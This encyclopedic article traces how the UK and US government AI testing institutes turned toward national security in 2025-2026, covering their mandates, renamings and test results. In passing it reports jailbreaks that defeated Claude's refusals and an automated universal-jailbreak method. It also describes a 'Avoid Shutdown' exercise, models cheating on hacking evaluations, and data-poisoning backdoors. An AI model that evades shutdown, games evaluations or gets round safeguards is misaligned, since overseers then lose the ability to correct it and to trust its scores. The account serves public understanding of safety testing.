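# The 2025 turn of the UK and US government AI testing institutes toward national security

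## How government testing of AI models worked before 2025

Government testing of AI models means that public employees, as well as the company selling a model, examine it for dangerous abilities. The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute for this work in November 2023. The British body (the UK institute, for short) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one (the US center) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took a further name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026. The fullest picture of the testing before the turn toward security comes from the two bodies' joint tests of two models in late 2024.

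Those two were frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In a pre-deployment review, someone outside the developer tests such a model before its release. Reviewers run evaluations, which the UK government, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass mark. Some evaluations measure capability. The testers give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice server, and count how often it succeeds. Other evaluations measure safeguards, the defenses that make a model refuse harmful requests. In these, the testers try to get around the refusals. A low capability score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers gave it a clumsy prompt or a broken tool.

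### Why governments wanted their own testers

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained that only the companies developing new AI models had been testing them for safety. He said the state should not let them "mark their own homework", Information Age reported in *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*. The Frontier AI Taskforce, the UK institute's predecessor, had used the same metaphor two months earlier when it called for tests by a neutral third party.

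Besides the conflict of interest, the UK government pointed out that company testing followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers also wanted officials who understood the technology well enough to make policy for it. They argued that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, judging whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work requires knowledge that states keep secret. The UK institute's founding document therefore contained a security argument fifteen months before "Security" was added to the institute's name.

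### Two institutes without powers

British ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano on its advisory board, alongside the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models, according to its chair (Hogarth, 2023).

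At Bletchley ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, backed a statement on testing, whose signatories the UK government listed in *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. On the same day the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised to explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper sorted this into four early priorities:

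- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons acquisition or large-scale disinformation.
- Societal impacts, including psychological harm, biased outputs and effects on democracy and trust.
- The safety and security of the system itself, for instance whether attackers can defeat its safeguards.
- Loss of control, the risk that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Testers would look for abilities such as deceiving operators, self-replication and the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

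The UK institute's first published results covered less ground. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* records that in spring 2024 the institute, with more than 30 technical researchers on staff, tested publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous operation. The list does not include societal impacts.

The US center began at almost the same time, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The government put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It had no models to test for most of a year. Seven large developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, as SC Media noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, but their general promise of transparency did not give testers access to unreleased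 models. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had still not given government testers their most advanced models before release. That month the two governments agreed to run at least one joint test.

Government testers gained access to AI models gradually. In June 2024 the UK institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and shared its results with the US center. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this access was probably as shallow as it could be, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. That argument relies only on what Anthropic did not say, but the concern behind it is sound, because testers with little time and only ordinary access can miss abilities that users later find.

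On 29 August 2024, the US center signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These set the terms on which it would receive major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The center also planned to work with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on safety.

These access agreements were voluntary. Neither body could block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. The UK government said in the founding paper that its institute was "not a regulator", would not call any system safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The institute's evaluations would depend on access that the companies had pledged and could presumably withdraw.

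### The joint tests of late 2024

Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, the US and UK institutes tested both models. Each institute ran its own tests, compared results with the other, and shared initial findings with the developer before release. The institutes published a technical report on Claude four weeks after its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and one on o1 thirteen days after its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

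The Claude test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test covered all of these except safeguards. The testers wrote that they had "a limited period of access" but did not say how many days. In that time, they ran trial versions on practice tasks and read the output for signs that a fault in the setup was holding the model back. They then fixed what they found and ran the full set, which they had to do twice for o1.

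Many tasks tested the model as an agent, a program that acts in steps. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, along with a record of what had happened so far. The model replied with a proposed action, and the software carried it out inside a sealed virtual computer and added the result to the next prompt. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

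**Hacking.** Both bodies used "capture the flag" challenges, where players break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The US center took 40 public challenges from a collection called Cybench and gave each model ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges the model solves at least once in ten attempts. For a human comparison, the center used the time the fastest team took on each challenge in the original competition. No model in either test solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

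The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Experts rated the skill each challenge required from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced nation state). Most were rated 1, "technical non-expert", or 2, "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years in the job), and none were rated 5 or 6. Staff also tested Claude by hand to see how much help it needed. On one apprentice-level challenge, a tester gave Claude the right strategy and skeleton code, but it still could not write a working exploit.

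To test software and AI development skills, the US center used nine tasks in which the agent had to improve a machine-learning program. A score of 0% represented the program's starting performance, and 100% generally represented the best human result on public leaderboards. The UK institute used its own set of software and general reasoning tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, an independent evaluator. The comparison models were GPT-4o, o1-preview and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus the upgraded Claude when o1 was tested, though not every test used all of them.

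| Test (tester) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
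| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, NIST judged o1 largely on par with models already on the market, except on Cybench. The margins of error there overlap (45% ± 8.0 against 35% ± 7.6), but o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography.

**Biology.** The US center used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work that PhD-level experts had also answered. It ran 1,166 of the questions, covering DNA and protein sequences, cloning, lab protocols, and reading figures and tables. Claude did clearly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than them on sequences once the center gave it programming tools for biology. The o1 model matched the experts on tables and did worse on the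 rest, though it matched them on cloning when the center used its most frequent answer from 20 tries. For o1, the center also rewrote 200 sequence questions to remove the answer choices, and scores mostly fell. Some of the wrong answers were off by a single digit, but the drop still suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores. The center remained uncertain what these results meant for real-world danger. The UK institute published none of its biology findings on either model.

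The safeguard tests produced the most one-sided results of the Claude evaluation. The UK institute reused a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat refusals, that its staff had tuned on the older Claude. The unadjusted prompt got the new model to comply with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public set on the first attempt, and with 97.8% within five attempts. A second, simple attack on Claude working as an agent raised compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%. The US center tried four jailbreaks and had another model grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, while under each of the four, at least half scored 4 or 5.

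The UK institute concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop determined actors, and both bodies added that other public models had the same weakness. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also cautions that built-in safeguards are only one of a developer's defenses. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model. The testers had no say in the decision to release it and had not claimed any.

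These scores are less precise than they look. The upgraded Claude appears in both reports, so its results can be compared. It scored 36% on the UK institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in the first report and 46% in the second, while its score on the US center's machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to 49%. Between the reports, the US center raised the number of attempts and the message limit, and the UK institute's count of apprentice tasks went from 14 to 13. With so few tasks, one extra success moves the score by about seven points. The o1 report also gives two apprentice-level scores for o1, 46% in its summary and 36% in its results section, and NIST used the lower one.

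The scores may also have been too low, because the testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and the early version of o1 they received had trouble using tools. The UK institute wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

The published reports were nonetheless detailed. They included scores for each task, error margins, known bugs, and the full instructions for the US center's automatic grader. The testers withheld the British biology results, the wording of the jailbreaks, and most details of the private tasks. Both reports opened with a warning against reading the findings as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

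### Security work before the renamings

The joint tests look narrow compared with the four British priorities of 2023. The hacking and biology tests fall under dual-use capabilities, and the jailbreak tests under system safety. None covered societal impacts. Only the AI development tasks and one exercise in the o1 test, named "Avoid Shutdown", touched on loss of control. In that exercise, the agent had to make sure that a program would write a certain value to a file after the agent had been shut down, while an adversary tried to prevent this. The o1 model succeeded in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Claude in 21%. The testers had asked the models to do this, and neither report tested whether a model would resist shutdown unasked. The published government tests therefore concentrated on misuse, the risk that people use a model to do harm, when both bodies still had "safety" in their names.

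The UK institute's test of Claude also covered crime. The institute had a private set of 115 requests for help with criminal activity, developed in consultation with the Home office, Britain's interior ministry. It used the questions on fraud and identity theft, illegal purchases and sales, and suicide or harm to oneself or others.

In the US, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking runs in the o1 test and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology testing.

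On 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude report, the US center formalized this cooperation by announcing a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. They came from the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. The members were to develop new evaluations together and carry out joint risk assessments and mock attacks. Their remit was broader than the scope of the two published reports and included nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

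The taskforce was backed by the National Security Memorandum on AI, a Biden-era directive. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called safe and trustworthy AI "a public safety and national security imperative". The taskforce continued after the administration changed and the body that chairs it was renamed. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies.

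## What the renamings changed in each institute's written mandate

The official texts show that both governments changed their institutes' mandates as well as their names, although the new names also fit the government testers' existing focus on misuse in 2024. British ministers removed most of the work on societal impacts, one of the UK institute's four original priorities, and left most of the rest of its mandate in place. The US Commerce Department gave its center six tasks, three of which concern foreign AI systems, foreign competition or foreign regulation.

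The British texts are a press release, a minister's letter and a written statement to Parliament. The American text is a statement from the commerce secretary, and NIST now lists the tasks from that statement on the center's web page. None of these texts is a law. It is easy to read too much into them, because a subject missing from a press release may still be in the institute's work plan.

### The political setting

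President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, as one of his first acts after returning to office. The next month, Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, as Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain's refusal was more surprising, and its government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security.

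Days later, on 14 February, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. Meyer saw this as part of a strategy of falling into line with Trump. The timing fits, but Kyle was not copying an American name change, since the US center kept "safety" in its name for almost four more months. He also gave Parliament other reasons, writing that the public expected such a body to deal with security and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. That growth would have pushed testers toward hacking and weapons even if the institute had kept its old name.

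In March 2025, before the US center was renamed, Wired reported that NIST had sent outside researchers who worked with the center a revised cooperation agreement. In it, NIST reportedly removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the list of skills it expected of these partners, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

### The British mandate

The UK government's 2023 founding paper, which set four priorities, is the baseline for comparison. Three documents from February 2025 together set out the new mandate. The government issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, on 14 February. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

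| Item | 2023 founding paper | February 2025 texts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Part of the dual-use priority | Main examples of "serious AI risks" | Kept |
| Loss of control | One of the four priorities | Absent on 14 February, present on 24 February | Kept |
| Strength of models' safeguards | Part of the system-safety priority | No mention | Unclear |
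| Crime | Cybercrime among the dual-use examples | New team; fraud and child sexual abuse named | Added |
| Work with the defense laboratory | Not a priority | Partnership announced | Added |
| Models from any country, open or closed | Not a priority | Instruction to take a leading role in testing them | Added |
| Bias | Part of the societal-impacts priority | Excluded by name | Dropped |
| Psychological harm | Part of the societal-impacts priority | No mention | Apparently dropped |

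The renaming gave crime, which the institute had already covered in its 2024 test of Claude, its own staff and a place near the top of the mandate. The criminal misuse team works jointly with the Home Office. It studies, among other things, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, and the government wanted it to find ways to stop abusers from using the technology. Ministers had announced earlier that month that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimized for producing such images, and the team's research would support that law.

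The institute may already have been working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organization, when the government announced their partnership. The government wrote in its press release that the institute "will" partner with the laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI. In a letter ten days later, Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with it. He also gave a narrower purpose, which was to assess dual-use scientific capabilities, meaning knowledge that serves both civilian research and weapons. The same documents also name the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners.

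Kyle gave the instruction on foreign models only on 24 February, when he told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In the statement to Parliament, he credited American companies with leading the way on security risks and argued that Britain had to examine models from every jurisdiction. Developers keep closed models on their own servers but let anyone download open ones, so the institute can test open models without a voluntary access agreement.

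Ministers described the removal of bias from the institute's mandate in two ways. In the press release, they wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which reads as a decision about the future. In the statement to Parliament, Kyle wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects and that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Kyle's account does not fit the institute's history, because the 2023 paper listed biased outputs among the things to test. Meyer also noted that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce bias when transport and emergency services use it.

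Freedom of speech is an odd thing to exclude, because it had not been one of the four priorities. The nearest items in the 2023 paper were large-scale disinformation and effects on democracy. Ministers may have chosen the phrase with Washington in mind, where the new administration objected to such work as censorship, but Kyle did not explain it. He still mentioned democracy, promising to protect citizens from people who would use AI against Britain's institutions and "democratic values". But he described harm to democracy as the work of an attacker, while in the 2023 paper it was something ordinary use of AI could cause.

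Kyle also told Onwurah that his department would instead deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption of AI across the economy. He did not give either program the job of testing new frontier models for bias, so no named body had the task of doing so before their release.

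Loss of control stayed in the institute's mandate, although the press release does not mention it and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". Ten days after the release, on 24 February, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. He wrote that Britain could not afford to ignore these risks and that the institute would be "critical to this mission". But he ranked loss of control, as a future risk, behind the present risks of weapons, hacking and crime.

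The renaming changed the institute's mandate, although Kyle had promised in the press release that its work "won't change" while announcing a "renewed focus" in the same sentence. His promise was plausible as a forecast about published tests, because the institute's first results and its joint tests with the US center had not covered societal impacts anyway. But until February 2025, an outsider could cite the founding paper and ask the institute why it had published no tests for bias, and after that the institute could answer that ministers had excluded the subject.

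### The American mandate

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's six tasks. The US institute and nine other government bodies had described their purpose earlier, in the founding text of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), issued in San Francisco in November 2024. They called themselves technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to minimize harm.

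| Task or aim | Situation in 2024 | Outcome in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on AI security, help with voluntary standards | In line with NIST's usual role | Kept |
| Voluntary agreements with developers, tests for risks to national security | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; two joint tests | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Coordination with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | TRAINS taskforce | Kept |
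| Assessment of US and adversary systems and of the international AI competition | Joint tests covered American models only | Added |
| Search for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Not part of the joint tests | Added |
| Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, US dominance of AI standards | Cooperation on AI safety through the network | Added |
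| Advancing AI safety | Stated aim of the network's members | Dropped |

The second task is now the basis for the center's testing of American models. It covers abilities that "may pose risks to national security", and the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not define "demonstrable", which ordinarily means that someone can show the risk, for example by having a model break into a practice server. A tester can also demonstrate bias, by sending a model the same job application under different names, but the task covers only national security risks, and bias is not usually one.

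Loss of control fits the mandate less clearly. Nobody can demonstrate the worst case in advance, but testers can demonstrate parts of it, such as a model that evades shutdown in an experiment. The mandate introduces its three examples with "such as", which leaves room for these tests and for work on nuclear security and critical infrastructure, two subjects that TRAINS covered but the examples omit. The mandate therefore permits work on loss of control but does not require it, while Kyle's letter mentions the subject explicitly.

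Lutnick's department also limited the center to leading "unclassified" evaluations. It did not say who would lead the classified ones.

The two tasks on adversaries' systems gave the center a new kind of work. The first, assessing "the state of international AI competition," differs from the joint tests of 2024 because it measures who is ahead, and the result can matter to the government even if the model tested is harmless. The second, closer to traditional security work, is to look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior." A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a system misbehave when it receives a particular input, and a foreign developer could plant one in a model that American companies then adopt. The department assigned this search only for adversaries' systems, although it wrote in the introduction that threats may lie in systems from the US and abroad.

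The last of the six tasks gave the US center a diplomatic role that has no counterpart in the British texts. The center was to represent American interests against foreign regulation of American technology and work for US dominance of international standards. It would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. These roles can conflict with measurement. If the center found that an American model gave real help with a biological weapon, the finding would give foreign regulators an argument for rules the center has to oppose. The task therefore created a milder form of the conflict of interest that government testing was meant to avoid.

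Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the change would free innovators from such limits. The complaint is hard to connect with anything the US center had done. It had no power to regulate, neither of its joint reports dealt with speech, and Lutnick gave no example. Although he objected to earlier uses of national security as a justification, he made it the basis of the center's tests, promising in the same statement that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

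Kyle put security in the UK institute's name and gave it as the reason for the whole reform. Lutnick named the US institute for standards and innovation instead. He treated security as the scope of its testing and devoted much of the mandate to competition with other countries.

### What observers made of the new names

Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The partners and advisers of his 2023 taskforce support this claim, but it omits the societal priority.

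That omission worried Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body. He told Meyer that a pared-back approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that he saw no plan to deal with them elsewhere. Kyle partly answered this concern ten days later, when he named the two departmental programs in his letter.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, was more concerned about the quality of the tests than about the missing topics. She took the defense partnership as a sign that the British government was moving toward using frontier AI in its military and security services. She argued that using such models in defense could itself damage national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data from them. She warned that "piecemeal or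 superficial scrutiny" in the name of security might clear systems before they were ready, and called for independent evaluation insulated from industry partnerships.

Ministers had described the partnership as a way to assess risks, not to approve military systems, so the first part of Khlaaf's reading claims more than the texts support. Her demand for independence applied more directly, because the government announced in the same press release a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

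Commentators disagreed more directly about the American renaming. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He said the tests of domestic and foreign models showed that the administration understood that innovation and security go together, but added that the center still needed enough resources and authority from lawmakers. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) instead saw a pivot away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, toward an approach that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

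Carson was right about the testing tasks, most of which have clear forerunners in 2024. Carvao explained the mandate as a whole better, since Carson's reading does not explain why a testing body should campaign against foreign regulation. But Carvao overstated the contrast between the old and new institutes, because the old one could not hold any company to account and the new one kept the tests for hacking and biological risks.

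### The international network also dropped "safety"

The network that the ten bodies founded in San Francisco also changed its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK institute issued the government's statement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, on 8 December. In it, ministers attributed the "re-focus" to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

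The international network's members replaced "safety" in its name with a description of their method, testing and measurement, rather than with "security". A body with almost any policy aim could accept that description. By then the British and American members had both dropped "safety" from their own names and replaced it with different words. A neutral name would have suited both, though the published explanation does not mention this. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, an account of a later meeting in Seoul, gives the network's purpose as advancing the science of AI evaluation, whereas the founding text referred to advancing AI safety.

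### A renaming that left the mandate alone

The US center's second renaming, in autumn 2026, is a useful comparison because its cause is known and was unrelated to the center. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had tried out the name at the UN General Assembly about a week earlier and then held a vote among his social media followers, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The order's stated reason, which Giella quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), is that the new term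 better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The passages she quoted do not give national security as a reason.

NIST revised its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. By 2 October it had announced that it was updating its communications, the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The State Department did not extend the new wording to its official titles until 20 October, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026). Within eight weeks of the order, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST was using the new name by 24 November, when it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a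 request for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much a model adds to what people can do.

On its page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), NIST lists the same six tasks as Lutnick did, in the same sequence. The list still includes the focus on "demonstrable risks" with its three examples, the adversaries' systems, and the opposition to foreign regulation. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout. The only other difference is that Lutnick twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in work on standards, where the page now has "NIST staff". The order did not call for that edit, which changes only who does the work.

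A new name alone is weak evidence of a new mandate. The Commerce Department changed the US institute's mandate in June 2025 by announcing new tasks along with a new name, but NIST kept the same tasks when it renamed the institute again in 2026.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The term therefore does not commit the center to studying superintelligence in the usual sense of a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. A narrower definition could change which systems the center's tasks cover, but only if Congress or the administration wrote it into the rules that govern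 the center. Existing contracts and earlier documents keep the old term, so the center's earlier model assessments still appear under the name CAISI.

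## What the UK institute has tested since its renaming

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the UK institute's work "won't change". It did change over the next 22 months, though not quite as critics of the new name had feared. The institute greatly expanded its research on whether AI systems stay under human control, built much harder hacking tests and continued to study how chatbots affect people. Its blog lists no tests for bias, which ministers had explicitly excluded.

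The blog also roughly shows where the effort went. The institute (AISI) published 23 posts in the year before the renaming and 72 between March 2025 and October 2026. About 40 of the later posts deal with one particular risk, and the rest mostly cover partnerships, software tools and testing methods.

| Area | Posts, March 2025 to October 2026 | Change since the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, control and oversight of AI systems | About 15 | Grew most |
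| Hacking | 8, all from 2026 | Grew, with harder tests |
| Effects on people and society | 7 | Continued, without bias |
| Safeguards | 6 | Continued |
| Crime | 3 | Gained its own team and tests |
| Chemistry and biology | 2, both from October 2026 | Continued, with little published |

These counts are crude, since one post may report months of testing and another may announce a new partner. The institute also grew from just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024 to more than 100, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI companies. With that growth, it would have published more even without the renaming, so the differences between the areas are more informative than the totals.

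The blog posts also omit tests that the institute reported only in summary. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the same report, AISI described its field as "national security and public safety", so it still presented its purpose as broader than national security.

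### Hacking

The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much harder the hacking tests have become. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and considered it too powerful for general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test the institute gave the model.

One test was a capture-the-flag challenge. At the practitioner and expert levels, the testers averaged results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed one before April 2025.

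A flag challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder has to complete dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, the institute built cyber ranges, simulated networks for practice attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It finished the attack in three of them, which no earlier model had done, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

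Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which covers the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computing sections, so its failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems.

The scores probably overstate the danger to a well-defended company. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it network access at the start. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. But the scores may also understate what the model can do, because its performance was still rising when it reached the token limit. In separate work, AISI found that a higher limit changes which tasks an agent can solve and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. Some of the apparent progress since 2024 may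 come from higher token limits.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones". The first completions of "Cooling Tower" are harder to dismiss, since one success is enough to show that a model can do it.

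The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

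The institute's hacking tests have covered foreign and open models, as Kyle instructed. In summer 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open Chinese models, hacked about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute and the US center also jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it behind the leading American closed models.

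In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations. This casts some doubt on all such scores, because a score obtained by cheating doesn't measure the skill the task was meant to test.

The timing suggests that the models' progress contributed more to this growth than the security label did. The institute had tracked hacking ability since 2023, and all eight blog posts on the subject came a year or more after the renaming, as models began to complete attacks they had previously failed.

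### Chemistry, biology and safeguards

The 2025 mandate put chemical and biological weapons first among the "serious AI risks", but the institute has published least about them. Its two blog posts on the subject both appeared on 26 October 2026 and concern barriers to misuse.

In one study, the institute tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers restrict who may use such tools, but this offers less protection than it seems to if an agent can rebuild a tool from the scientific paper describing it.

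The other study examined open protein models whose developer had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. According to AISI, the filtering was effective and selective, but might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). That is a serious weakness in an open model, because anyone can download and fine-tune it.

The institute had also reportedly found several serious weaknesses in an unreleased model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Little of this work is public. The renaming does not explain this, since the institute also withheld its biology results from the joint tests of 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name.

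The institute kept testing safeguards, although ministers did not mention them in the texts of February 2025. In May 2025 it published a worked example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. In September it described continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure. In February 2026 it presented an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it for many different harmful requests. The 2024 testers had reused a jailbreak that staff had tuned by hand, and automation makes it easier to repeat such a test on each new model.

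AISI also studied data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to create a backdoor. AISI concluded that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed.

### Crime

The criminal misuse team has changed how the institute tests whether models help with crime. In 2024, testers sent Claude requests for criminal help and counted how often it complied. In early 2026, the institute published a framework for measuring how much text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The framework comes closer to measuring harm, since a model may comply with a request and still give useless help.

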